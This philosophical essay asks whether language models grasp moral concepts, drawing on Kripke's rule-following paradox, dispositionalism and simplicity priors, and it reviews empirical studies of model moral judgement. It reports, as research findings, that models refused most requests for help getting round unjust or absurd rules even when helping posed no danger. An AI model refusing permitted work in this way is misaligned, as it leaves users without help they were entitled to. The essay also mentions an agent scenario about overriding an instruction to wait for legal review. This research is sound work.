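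Language models do less well when someone asks for help in breaking a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected responses from 18 model configurations to requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when helping posed no separate danger, but 57.5% of the responses engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience. A tester who looked only at the refusals might conclude that the models judge actions by whether they break a rule, while one who read the discussions would conclude that many of them can distinguish breaking a rule from doing wrong. A refusal isn't itself a moral verdict, since a shop assistant can refuse to bend the returns policy without implying that bending it would be wrong. Still, the results give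 us a reason not to infer someone's concept from a single kind of behaviour.

Severe testing works only against rival rules that someone has thought of. An afternoon of testing can make it improbable, for example, that the verdicts follow the rule "widely condemned".

### Imitation as a rival

Imitation, which is not a moral rule, is one of the most likely rival explanations, and it gives rise to the facsimile problem. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, discusses the problem with Joshua May, a philosopher there who wrote the *Nature* paper with Haas and her colleagues. Models have been trained on most of the internet, including the standard test questions and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma may show only that the model had an answer to copy.

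As part of its remedy, the paper recommends adversarial questions that no model has seen, designed so that a system that guesses what the questioner wants to hear will get them wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The paper also recommends repeating each scenario in different words and formats, because researchers have found models that give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended.

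Other tests look for positive signs that a model responds to the right considerations. The tester varies a scenario one feature at a time, including some features that matter morally and some that don't. For example, deceiving your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge's verdict should change when the party is added but not when Monday becomes Tuesday. Each such comparison excludes a family of deviant rules, such as those that ignore the purpose of the lie or those that depend on the calendar.

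A good enough imitator could pass these tests too. But it would have to follow the morally relevant features through combinations that nobody had written about, and it's then less clear what it means to call this imitation. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The paper also notes that morality varies between cultures and domains, so there may be no single pattern of verdicts to look for, however clever the questions are.

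### Rules that depend on the wording

Some deviant rules are much cruder than wrong*. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In the original scenarios that set pets against humans, the option labelled "Case 1" spared the pets about three times as often as it spared the humans, so a model following the rule "always pick Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to people.

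When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the small model LLaMa2-7B-chat almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences nearly all reversed. An ordinary experiment thus detected a highly deviant rule, "choose (B)".

They then balanced the scenarios and put them to four models in 16 formulations that differed only in labels, order, punctuation and similar details. LLaMa3.1-70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 for 12.61% of the scenarios. The other three did so for between 0% and 1.28%. A coin tossed 16 times would land the same way every time about once in 33,000 attempts, so the largest model's answers were far from random, but for most scenarios they still changed with the formulation.

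A person can have a moral concept and still be unable to settle a dilemma. Someone who has no opinion on whether to spare a fit man or an unfit one may well answer differently on different days. So Oh and Demberg also tried an easy choice, between killing people and sparing them. LLaMa3.1-70B chose correctly 99.35% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94.12% with the letters, and was right in all 16 formulations for 64.52% of the scenarios. Its accuracy with the letters fell to 79% when (B) came before (A), which is an unusual order. For that model and that kind of case, the results largely exclude rules about labels. They exclude almost nothing else, since a model applying "illegal", "harmful" or wrong* would also choose to spare the pedestrians.

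These models are old, but wording also affects newer ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes tests on nine leading models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a growing chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape. The researchers worded each scenario in five ways while keeping the facts and figures the same, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. In the worst case, changing only the wording changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

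Both courses of action were defensible, so neither counts as an error. But an undecided model would have divided its choices in roughly the same way under every wording, so a swing of 99 points means that the wording determined the choice. That was the largest shift in the experiment, and we can infer little from it about the typical one. Still, none of the nine models behaved coherently in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another. A 3/n bound based on a clean record in customer service may therefore not hold for chemical leaks.

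### Rules that miss what matters

Moral test questions usually come with the relevant facts already picked out and described in words like "steal" and "betray", so a system could do well by reacting to those words. For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two experiments. In both, six language models and some members of the public analysed 12 short scenarios. Human judges (590 in one experiment, 586 in the other) then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and said which was better at picking out the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing missing information.

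With scenarios from published collections, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The other experiment used new scenarios without the loaded words and with irrelevant detail added. In that experiment, three of the six models did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a human answer. The other three models did not differ significantly from the public, and neither did the professional philosophers recruited for comparison.

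The published scenarios could not exclude a rule like "react to words of blame", and the new ones gave some evidence that a few models relied on such cues. That evidence is fairly weak, though, because there were only 12 scenarios, the judges may have responded to style, and the researchers had selected the best of several human answers.

Most of the same team reached a more favourable conclusion with a much larger test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026). They gave eight recent models 1,000 generated cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They repeated the cases with an emotional story beforehand, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation as a distraction. A separate program scored how similar pairs of lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Lists from unrelated cases scored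 between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists from the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86.

This is good evidence against rules that make the moral content of a case depend on the mood of a nearby story, but weaker evidence about smaller changes. The score is an average over all the features on a list, so a model could drop the one feature that decides the case and still score far higher than two unrelated cases would. The number of features did often change. A system that produced the same bland list every time would score perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who judges by wrong* would also do well, since irrelevant stories don't change how many people an act affects or whether it is legal.

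A model's verdict may also change even when its list stays the same. Some of the distracting stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and others, who found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be true of the same system if it recognised what mattered but something else then influenced its decision.

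That earlier study is one of several pessimistic results that Zhu and Lazar (2026) respond to in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Their main target was MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote marking criteria for moral dilemmas and models scored only about 60 to 75% against them. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because the philosophers had written lists of criteria and the models had written essays. When they asked three leading models to write criteria too, the models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists.

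They also found that 5,043 of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria broke the benchmark's instruction to describe what most good answers would include. They had one model rewrite those criteria and another check the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, though their essays had not changed.

The low scores were therefore poor evidence that models overlook moral considerations. Models can name most of them, as the high scores are good evidence for, and this counts against narrow rivals such as a rule based only on legality. But after the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, about the same as GPT-5.4 and better than Claude Sonnet 4. One explanation, close to the one Zhu and Lazar prefer, is that moral analysis takes surprisingly little capability and even small models pick up the relevant knowledge in training. It seems at least as likely that the new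 criteria are so general that almost any competent essay meets them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons, and a good imitator could also name the considerations.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models are imitating moral reasoning. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another model sort more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. That model placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where people appeal to universal principles. About 20% of human adults reason that way. Kasat and colleagues call the imitation "moral ventriloquism".

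High-minded language is weak evidence of imitation, since a person who had read as much philosophy as these models might talk the same way. The other finding bears more directly on the facsimile problem. Some models, mostly mid-sized ones, cited lofty principles but made choices that fitted a lower stage. For those models, the stated reasons are a poor guide to the rule behind the choice. In most of the 13 models, reasons and choices broadly agreed.

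### Why trust a person's record more

Kripke's example was a person, and the sceptic's whole argument about a language model's verdicts also applies to Ben's. Yet most people would readily conclude from 400 sensible verdicts that Ben knows what "wrong" means, while many would hesitate, perhaps only out of prejudice, to conclude the same about a model with the same record.

The best defence of it is that Ben resembles the tester. He has the same kind of brain, and he learned the word in the same way, from parents, quarrels and punishments in a world much like hers. She doesn't switch to judging acts by their legality when they affect a million people, so it would be odd if he did. If two people go on in the same way from the same examples, this is presumably because of something they share, even if neither could say what it is. The tester therefore has a reason to expect Ben's verdicts to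 go on matching her own. This doesn't answer the constitutive question, because the sceptic can also ask which concept the tester has.

Suppose she thinks that one person in 1,000 follows some particular deviant rule, and that one model in ten does. If each clean verdict multiplies the odds by nine, three extra ones from the model more than make up the difference. So her greater initial trust in people saves her very little work when she can name the rival, but it makes a large difference for rivals that nobody has thought of. No list of test cases can give her assurance against those, but shared biology and upbringing give her some, because whatever steers her away from a strange rule probably steers Ben away from it too.

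The same assurance applies partly to models. They learned from a vast amount of human writing, including people's moral arguments, so in a sense they share people's upbringing, though not their biology. That may not be enough for them to extend the examples as people do, and there is direct evidence that they sometimes don't. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and scrambled letters changed models' survey answers, though people are known to be robust to such changes. Kilov and colleagues describe work on models that beat people on ethics datasets but made moral mistakes that people rarely make.

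Seth Lazar, who worked on several of these studies, gives another example in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing more of some good or bad thing than the one before, and asked models to choose between each rung and a range of other statements. A coherent judge should favour a rung more often the better it is. The best models scored between 70 and 80% for coherence, against 10% for one model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They seemed to do worse on statements unlike those in their training. Lazar suspects that the steady character that training gives a model may not extend to unfamiliar situations, but his group has not yet tested this.

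Humans have made moral mistakes too. People who accepted slavery had the same biology as those who abolished it, and often the same upbringing. The two sides could argue about whether slavery was wrong, which suggests that they shared a concept and disagreed about what it applied to. So shared biology and upbringing may be better evidence that people mean the same thing by "wrong" than that they will judge well. Someone deciding whether to rely on a person or a machine usually cares more about good judgement than about shared meaning.

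People also behave unpredictably when they gain power they have never had before, and Arvan worries about this sort of untested situation with AI. Lazar points out that courts, other accountability institutions and informal disapproval help to keep human inconsistency in check. Societies have relied on these rather than on more thorough tests of candidates' moral concepts. When we trust a person's moral record, we are therefore partly trusting those arrangements, and Lazar is investigating whether similar ones could work for AI.

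If one doctor in 1,000 has a strange idea of what she owes her patients, the harm is limited to her own patients, and her colleagues may notice that her judgements differ from theirs. A strange idea in a model is shared by every copy of it, so asking another copy for a second opinion doesn't help.

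## Dispositions as the basis of moral grasp

If anyone had asked Ben about the parliament that strips two million people of their citizenship, he would have called its decision wrong. Nobody asked, so the verdict isn't in his record. It still seems to be a fact about him that he would have given it, just as it is a fact about a wine glass in a cupboard that it would break if someone dropped it. A *disposition* is a standing tendency like this to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not they ever arise. Someone who meant wrong* would have a different disposition, because he would want to know whether the parliament had acted legally.

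Semantic dispositionalism is the view that meaning consists in such tendencies. On this view, Ben means wrong and not wrong* because of how he would judge cases he has never met. This is an attractive answer to the constitutive question because dispositions extend far beyond the verdict record and are not mysterious. But as Guardo (2021) explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, dispositionalists are trying to explain meaning in terms of something else, so they can't use the notion of meaning, or of the answer that a meaning makes correct, to say which dispositions count.

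Kripke objected that people have too few dispositions, that some of these are dispositions to make mistakes, and that what someone would say is different from what she should say.

### Too few dispositions

Some numbers are so long that Anna would die before she finished reading them, so she would give no answer if asked to add them. Kripke's sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Every answer Anna has given or would give then fits both functions.

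This problem is smaller for moral words, because a case that affects two million people takes one sentence to describe, and Ben can judge it as easily as a case that affects two. His dispositions therefore exclude the original wrong*, along with any version whose cut-off he can understand. The sceptic needs a rule that departs from "wrong" only in cases too long for Ben to take in. Someone who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would read about seven billion words, so the rule could depart from "wrong" only for acts whose relevant facts would take, say, ten billion words to state.

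Perhaps nothing settles how "wrong" applies to such acts. That would be easier to accept than a sum with no definite answer, since many people already doubt that every moral question has one. But some of these acts are real. A full account of what a world war did to everyone in it would probably exceed ten billion words, and people think they can call such a war wrong.

Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. A person might likewise have an extended disposition to give the sum of numbers too large for her to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian objected in 2015 that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, but the person might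 need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

In a 2020 defence of dispositionalism, Jared Warren found a way to do without the bigger brain. Guardo explains it with column addition. Suppose Anna has to add 714,231,723,055,439 and 231,135,230,349,825. She starts at the right with 9 + 5, writes 4 and carries 1. Next she adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, and then 4 + 8 to get 12, so she writes 2 and carries 1. Even if she is so slow that she will die before the fourteenth column and never give the answer, she is already disposed to add 1 and 3, the digits in that column, and to add the digits in every other column. Warren says that someone with all these linked dispositions has a *composite disposition* to give the sum.

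When Anna adds two numbers, each column holds two digits and either a carried 1 or nothing, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 kinds of column. She can deal with all 200 using the brain she has, and together her dispositions to do so seem to fix an answer for numbers of any length.

Guardo finds this promising as a reply to the objection about numbers, but doubts that a composite disposition is a disposition. He compares having one to having bought the bricks for a house but not the house. The sceptic can also ask how the small dispositions combine. Carl could have the same 200 small dispositions as Anna, one for each kind of column, but follow a rule that says to write only zeros after the trillionth column. Neither of them will ever get that far. The dispositionalist has to say that Anna's dispositions combine in the ordinary way, and it is hard to say what makes that way ordinary without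 mentioning addition.

### Whether moral judgement has steps

For some moral thinkers, judgement works rather like column addition. Suppose Clara judges an act by taking the people it affects one at a time and adding up how much better or worse off each becomes. Her verdict on an act that affects ten billion people breaks down into small judgements she could easily make, plus a long sum. If anyone has composite dispositions, Clara has one to reach that verdict.

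When most people judge an act, the weight they give to one feature depends on which others are present. Consent makes the difference between an assault and an operation, yet it does little to excuse a man who buys a willing slave. A promise matters a great deal, unless it was made at gunpoint. If each of the ten features in the earlier example counted by a fixed amount for or against an act, ten small dispositions would settle all 1,024 kinds of case. But the weight Ben gives to consent in one case doesn't fix its weight in the next, so he could need up to 1,024 dispositions, one for each kind of case.

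Someone who lists moral considerations one by one must still decide at the end what they amount to together. Column addition has no such step, because a person adding in columns never has to consider the whole sum at once. So Warren's method suits moral views that resemble a calculation, but probably not other views. Those views need the method less, though, since people can take in most of the cases they meet without it.

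### Dispositions to make mistakes

Some people regularly forget to carry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, so he hasn't made a mistake.

C. B. Martin and John Heil replied in 1998 that someone can have a disposition that doesn't show itself because something interferes with it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) accept this when the interference comes from outside, such as a loud noise that makes someone slip, but not when it comes from the person's own failings. They compare two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds an enzyme to his drink so that it won't upset him. He remains lactose intolerant, but the enzyme stops it from showing. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, and nobody says he is lactose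 intolerant with a built-in remedy. By the same reasoning, if Smith's own forgetfulness stops him from giving the sum, he has no hidden disposition to give it. This matters for morality because many moral mistakes come from a person's own failings. Ben, for example, may judge a theft more harshly when the thief has a foreign name, even in a quiet room with all the time he wants.

Warren's solution is to count only some dispositions. On this account, Anna means plus if, in normal conditions, she would give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and if the share of other answers shrinks towards zero as she checks and rechecks. Conditions are normal when nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her thinking, so she isn't drunk, exhausted or breathing fumes. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, notes that oxygen also affects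 how people think, and that Warren has to appeal to the conditions in which human minds evolved to explain why oxygen doesn't count as interference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Anna might mean some quus-like function and give the sum by mistake every time, even in normal conditions. I don't think this objection alone should worry Warren much. If meaning consists in dispositions to respond in normal conditions, a person who always gives the sum in those conditions doesn't mean quus, so the case is impossible. The objection needs examples in which what a person means clearly differs from what they are stably disposed to answer.

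In one of Berg's examples, a man who is sober and looking in good light calls both elms and beeches "elms". He knows that these are different trees and that "elm" is the name of only one of them. It seems obvious that he is making mistakes, but on Warren's account he means elm-or-beech by "elm" and is right every time.

The moral counterpart is a slave trader who is calm and well rested and who, however often he reconsiders, never finds anything wrong with selling a child away from her mother. On Warren's account, the word "wrong" as the trader uses it doesn't apply to selling slaves, so he and the abolitionists weren't really disagreeing, which can't be right. Calm, settled error is rare in arithmetic but common in moral judgement, so this problem is much worse for a theory of moral concepts than for a theory of "+".

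A dispositionalist could count how someone responds to considerations as well as the verdicts he gives. Perhaps the trader would be moved by an argument about the mother's suffering, or would change his mind if he had to change places with her. Someone who meant something else by "wrong" would find such considerations irrelevant. Counting these responses would also help with the man who sincerely believes that only the law has authority over large matters. His verdicts match wrong* in every possible case, but he would treat an argument against the law's authority as a challenge to them. This improves the account, but the theorist must now say which changes of mind reveal what the trader meant all along and which amount to his adopting a new concept.

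Berg also raises the problem of words that apply to nothing. A woman who mistakes distant white horses for unicorns means unicorn by "unicorn", but this can't consist in a disposition to apply the word to unicorns, because there aren't any. If the moral nihilist is right that nothing is wrong, then Ben's grasp of "wrong" likewise can't consist in a disposition to apply it to wrong acts.

### What someone would say and what she should say

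That leaves Kripke's objection about the gap between what Anna *would* answer and what she *should* answer. The best reply is that this "should" depends on what she wants. Guardo, who rejects dispositionalism for other reasons, points out that its defenders already accept that Anna ought to answer 125 if she wants to give the true answer. Lane similarly argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that anyone who wants to be understood has a practical reason to use words consistently. This seems enough to get from a speaker's dispositions to what she ought to do.

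The fact that "wrong" is about what people ought not to do doesn't make this objection harder to answer, because that "ought" is different from the "should" that governs Ben's use of the word. That Ben has a concept of what people ought not to do can be a plain psychological fact, just as the fact that he has a concept of beauty needn't be a beautiful one. The "should" that governs his use of "wrong" still requires something to make one verdict the true one, which returns us to the problem of mistakes.

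### Why some dispositions count and others don't

Ben is disposed to condemn a friend's lie when he is sober and to laugh it off when he is drunk. He has both dispositions now, whether he is drunk or sober. Similarly, many people are disposed to grant a favour if someone asks politely and to refuse if they ask rudely. Guardo's *Privilege Argument* is that dispositionalists cannot justify letting the sober disposition, rather than the drunken one, determine what Ben means.

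Dispositionalists can't say that Ben's sober verdicts are the correct ones, because which verdicts are correct depends on what he means, and his dispositions were supposed to settle that. The fact that he is usually sober doesn't help unless someone can explain why the usual verdict should be the correct one. Guardo replies that even if Warren is right that Anna's stable answers in normal conditions match addition everywhere, this only makes the theory's results acceptable. It gives no reason to think that meaning consists in those dispositions rather than others. He thinks he is asking for no more than other reductive theories provide. For example, neuroscientists who say that the brain stores general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex can point to brain scans and to patients with brain damage.

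A dispositionalist could answer that people use words to communicate, and that drunken answers are too erratic for anyone to rely on. This is a decent reason to care more about sober dispositions, but it is less clear that it shows they fix meaning, since a consistent drunk would pass the same test. Philosophers who treat meaning as irreducible don't have to explain why some dispositions fix meaning and others don't. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* avoids the problem another way, by giving up on correctness. It treats meaning as agreement between people's dispositions or, for someone on their own, as stability in that person's dispositions. Ben and the tester could then agree in their verdicts, but there would be no concept that either of them could misapply.

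### Bealer's ideal thinker

Bealer's account of determinate possession also relies on how a thinker would judge new cases, but only when her mind is working well enough. A close variant of his polygon example appears in another of his 1990s papers, "Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy". According to *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), a university course handout, this version concerns a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", for closed plane figures with five or more straight sides. She never defines it, and by chance she has neither applied it to triangles or rectangles nor refused to.

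Bealer thinks that, as with "polygon", if a speaker grasps the concept of a multigon determinately, triangles and rectangles will seem to her to be multigons if and only if they are. Her past use fits two concepts, one that requires at least five sides and one that doesn't, just as Ben's verdicts fit both wrong and wrong*. Her intuition about the new case shows which concept she had.

Bealer's revised account depends on the answers a person could in principle reach by intuition, and he describes how she might reach them. She collects her intuitions about examples, works out the theory that best fits them, and tests it against further intuitions. She repeats this process, acquiring new concepts as she goes, until the answer stops changing.

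Bealer interprets "could in principle" very broadly. He imagines a tribe whose members fall into a coma and die whenever a treatment is about to make them clever enough to consider the test question. The laws of nature in their world rule out any way around this. He thinks they can still understand their own sentences determinately, because it is possible, in the widest sense, for thinkers in the same epistemic position to go on to answer the question.

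Bealer suggests that his account could solve Kripke's puzzle. On his account, someone who understands the question "What is 1000 + 2?" and is thinking clearly enough must have intuitions that settle it correctly. This again assumes that she has a definite concept, as Bealer acknowledges. He aims to clarify what possessing a concept involves, not to reduce it to something else, so Guardo's argument against reductive theories doesn't apply to him.

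The course handout raises a related worry about moral permissibility. On Bealer's account, intuitions about what is permissible are evidence if they are reliable, and they are reliable if the person fully understands permissibility. To find out whether Ben fully understands permissibility, a tester would need to know whether his intuitions are true, but those intuitions were supposed to be the evidence about what is permissible.

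### Ideal conditions for a moral judge

Bealer's list of good cognitive conditions, which includes intelligence, attentiveness and memory, contains no moral terms. But these conditions may not be enough to identify who has a moral concept. A brilliant and attentive man who feels nothing for anyone might conclude that cruelty is fine when nobody finds out, and more intelligence might only improve his arguments. Bealer can reply that such a man doesn't fully grasp the concept. But then we can't use the conditions to identify who has the concept, because we need to know who has it before we can say whose answers count.

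The obvious remedy is to add to the list, for instance by requiring knowledge of all the *relevant* facts. But which facts are relevant is a moral question, so this requirement is not neutral. A theorist can avoid the problem by requiring knowledge of all the non-moral facts, relevant or not, though no human mind could hold them. An objection from Guardo applies here. A diamond cup would break if someone first gave it the microscopic structure of glass, but this is no reason to call the cup fragile as it is. Likewise, what Ben would say with an unlimited mind may show very little about Ben as he is.

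Impartiality can be defined without moral words, as giving everyone's interests the same weight. But suppose a mother can either pay for her daughter's violin lessons or send the money to a charity that would use it to save a stranger's life. Moral philosophers disagree about whether she may put her daughter first, so a theorist who makes the ideal judge impartial has already taken a side. Sympathy has the same problem. A man who looks at photographs of a famine may think it wrong not to give away half his salary, and think otherwise a week later. To decide which judgement is distorted, we need a view about how much he ought to give.

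So a theorist can describe ideal conditions for moral judgement in non-moral terms, but the reasons for choosing one description over another will be moral. Guardo finds the same fault in proposals about "+", where the only reason to prefer some ideal conditions is that people in them add correctly. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce moral grasp to dispositions. It isn't a problem for a tester, who can use her own moral concepts to decide when Ben is judging well.

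### The dispositions of a fixed network

A language model's weights are the numbers that its developers adjust during training and that stay fixed afterwards. Given any input, the model uses them to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights therefore determine the probability that the model would answer "wrong" to any moral question it can accept as input, even one that nobody ever asks. If that probability is 96%, the other answers look like Anna's occasional slips.

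In this respect dispositionalism suits a model better than it suits Ben. His dispositions change with sleep, age and the experience of sitting the test, whereas a tester can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time. A model also has a vast number of dispositions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100,000, or 10^500,000, possible inputs. Most are gibberish, but the weights determine a response to each one.

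Handfield and Bird's distinction also applies to language models. A separate program that deletes some of the model's replies is like Joon's enzyme, because it leaves the model's own dispositions unchanged. Further training that stops the model from producing those replies is more like what Jim's body does. The model no longer has the simple disposition to give them, though it may have a disposition to give them when a user words the request cleverly.

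It is much harder to say which prompts count as normal conditions. Warren's test is whether anything is interfering with the thinker, and drink interferes with Ben. An odd prompt doesn't interfere with a model in this way. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels on the options and their models' verdicts changed too, nothing in the models had broken down. The same is true when a user tells a model to answer as a pirate who admires theft. By Warren's test almost every prompt is normal, so a model whose verdict depends on the wording has no general disposition about the case.

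One could instead count only prompts that resemble the model's training text, by analogy with Warren's appeal to evolution, but that text may include sermons, war propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers. If the normal prompts are the ones users typically send, gaining new users could change a model's concept of wrongness without changing its weights. A developer could specify which prompts the model is for, but the developer's intentions already have content, so this would explain what the model means by appealing to what someone else means. A tester who prefers clear, neutral wording because it produces sensible verdicts is again choosing dispositions because they give the right answers.

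Warren requires a thinker's answers to be stable as she rechecks them. Lane raises a prior objection, that dispositionalists simply assume they can tell when someone has met the same sign, or given the same response, again. Repeating the exact tokens to a model is easy but shows little, because the weights give the same probabilities every time. A useful recheck would reword the question, but a dispositionalist isn't yet entitled to say that two wordings express the same moral question, because that amounts to saying they have the same meaning.

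A tester also has to decide which prompts matter before she can measure anything, because the 3/n bound covers only the kind of prompt she samples. The bound holds however many inputs are possible, so the existence of 10^500,000 possible inputs is not by itself a reason to give up on testing. If grasping a concept consists in having the right dispositions, each verdict is more direct evidence of grasp than a cough is of pneumonia, because it shows her a small part of the grasp itself.

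A behavioural test samples only a very small part of a person's moral dispositions. A single scenario with 300 details, each of which could go either of two ways, has 2^300 versions, or about 2 × 10^90, and a test of 3,000 questions can include at most 3,000 of them. A tester who asks only short, clearly worded questions also sees none of the versions in which the question comes at the end of a long argument, or from someone who is trying to get a bad answer.

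## Simplicity as evidence of the rule a learner has acquired

No tester will see most of Ben's moral dispositions, so anyone who trusts his record has to assume something about the rest. A natural assumption is that he goes on in the simplest way. Stating wrong* takes the word "wrong", a cut-off, and a second standard for cases above it. Nothing in Ben's verdicts or upbringing required the cut-off or the second standard. A tester might think Ben is more likely to have the concept wrong than wrong* because wrong is simpler, as the doctor in Leeds thinks influenza more likely than plague because influenza is common.

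### Kripke's comparison with electrons

Kripke discusses this reply on pages 37 to 39 of his book and rejects it. He says simplicity can help people choose between competing hypotheses but can't establish what the hypotheses are about. A lecture handout, *The paradox and the solution* (2020), explains this through his example of electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, so they accept the hypothesis that most simply explains what they can observe. A higher being who could see the electrons wouldn't need to rely on simplicity. Simplicity is a substitute for direct access to a fact, but according to the sceptic there is no fact about what Anna meant, so even an omniscient God couldn't see one.

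Simplicity also gives the wrong answer to the constitutive question, because people have complicated concepts. A beginner at chess might play her first fifty games without using the en passant capture, an odd exception in the rules. All her moves would then fit a simpler set of rules without it. If the simplest rule that fits her moves determined what she meant by "legal move", she would mean something different from other players, even if she had learned the full rules on her first day.

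According to PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning*, Kripke holds that we can't invoke simplicity to rule out candidates like quaddition. He is right that simplicity can't be what makes it true that someone means one rule rather than another, but it could still be evidence of which rule they mean. Kripke's objection is that there is no fact for it to be evidence of. If there is such a fact, simplicity can help us find it, just as it helps us find facts about electrons. In an example from *Explaining away Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, a man says "I love Sarah" for the first time, and the sceptic suggests that by "love" he has always meant "quove", which means "hate" when applied to Sarah and "love" when applied to anyone else. Sarah has good reason to think he doesn't mean "quove", if he means anything definite by the word.

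Even a tester who accepts the sceptic's conclusion can use simplicity to make predictions. The handout mentions instrumentalists, who choose the simplest theory because it is useful and don't claim that it describes anything real. A tester could take the same attitude to Ben's concept of wrongness. The tester would be predicting whether Ben will say "wrong" when asked about the parliament, which is a fact about his future behaviour whatever he means by the word.

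### The odds against a longer rule

Suppose we write every rule as a string of ones and zeros in some fixed language. Let L be the length of a rule's shortest description in bits, and give the rule a prior probability of 2^−L. (The language must be one in which no complete description is the beginning of another, which keeps the total of all these probabilities from exceeding one.) If the description of wrong* is 20 bits longer than that of wrong, then:

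- prior odds of wrong against wrong* = 2^20 = 1,048,576 to 1
- odds after the test = prior odds × (probability of the verdicts if Ben's rule is wrong ÷ their probability if it is wrong*)

For acts that affect fewer than a million people, the two rules give the same verdicts, so the fraction in brackets is 1. The odds are about a million to one before the test and stay there after 400 verdicts or four million. All of the tester's confidence that Ben's rule is "wrong" rather than "wrong*" comes from the prior.

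Verdicts on larger acts could still change her mind. Suppose Ben judges seven of them by legality alone, and the verdicts are independent and each nine times more likely if his rule is wrong*. Together they would multiply the odds in favour of wrong* by 9^7 = 4,782,969, making it between four and five times more likely than wrong. A tester with a strong preference for simplicity can therefore still learn that someone has a strange rule, provided she asks about cases where the rules differ.

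Picking one number out of a million takes about twenty bits, so specifying a cut-off at 1,372,604 people would take roughly that many. A cut-off at exactly a million takes fewer because the number has a short description, 10^6. Round numbers and memorable dates are therefore more plausible cut-offs than arbitrary ones.

The tester may care only whether Ben has a cut-off, not which one. There are about a million possible 20-bit cut-offs, so if each resulting rule is a million times less likely than *wrong*, together they are about as likely as *wrong*. But a description of a deviant rule must also state that there is an exception and what happens beyond the cut-off. If that takes 15 bits in addition to the number, all these rules together start at least 2^15 = 32,768 times less likely than *wrong*. Arvan's point that infinitely many deviant functions fit the data has less force here, because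 infinitely many rules can have a small total probability if the longer ones are improbable enough.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, considers a quantity Y that equals 2, 6, 8 and 18 when X is 1, 3, 4 and 9. The obvious hypothesis is Y = 2X, but Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9) also fits, because the added term is zero at each of the four points. When X is 7, the first hypothesis gives 14 and the second gives −130.

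The second formula is much longer, but we can shorten it by inventing a symbol. Let A$B mean A × B + (B − 1)(B − 3)(B − 4)(B − 9). The second formula is then Y = 2$X. Any hypothesis becomes short if we give it a name, and we can't dismiss the name as an abbreviation unless we can say which terms are basic.

The same trick works with wrong*. Define a companion word, wrong†:

- an act that affects fewer than a million people is wrong† if it is illegal
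- an act that affects a million people or more is wrong† if it is wrong

A learner whose basic terms were wrong* and wrong† would need a cumbersome definition of our word "wrong". She would define an act as wrong if it affects fewer than a million people and is wrong*, or if it affects a million or more and is wrong†. She needs a cut-off to describe our rule, just as we need one to describe hers. Goodman makes the same point about green and grue. In the learner's language, "wrong" could take 20 more bits to state than her own rule, so a prior that favours shorter rules would make it about a million times less likely before any evidence.

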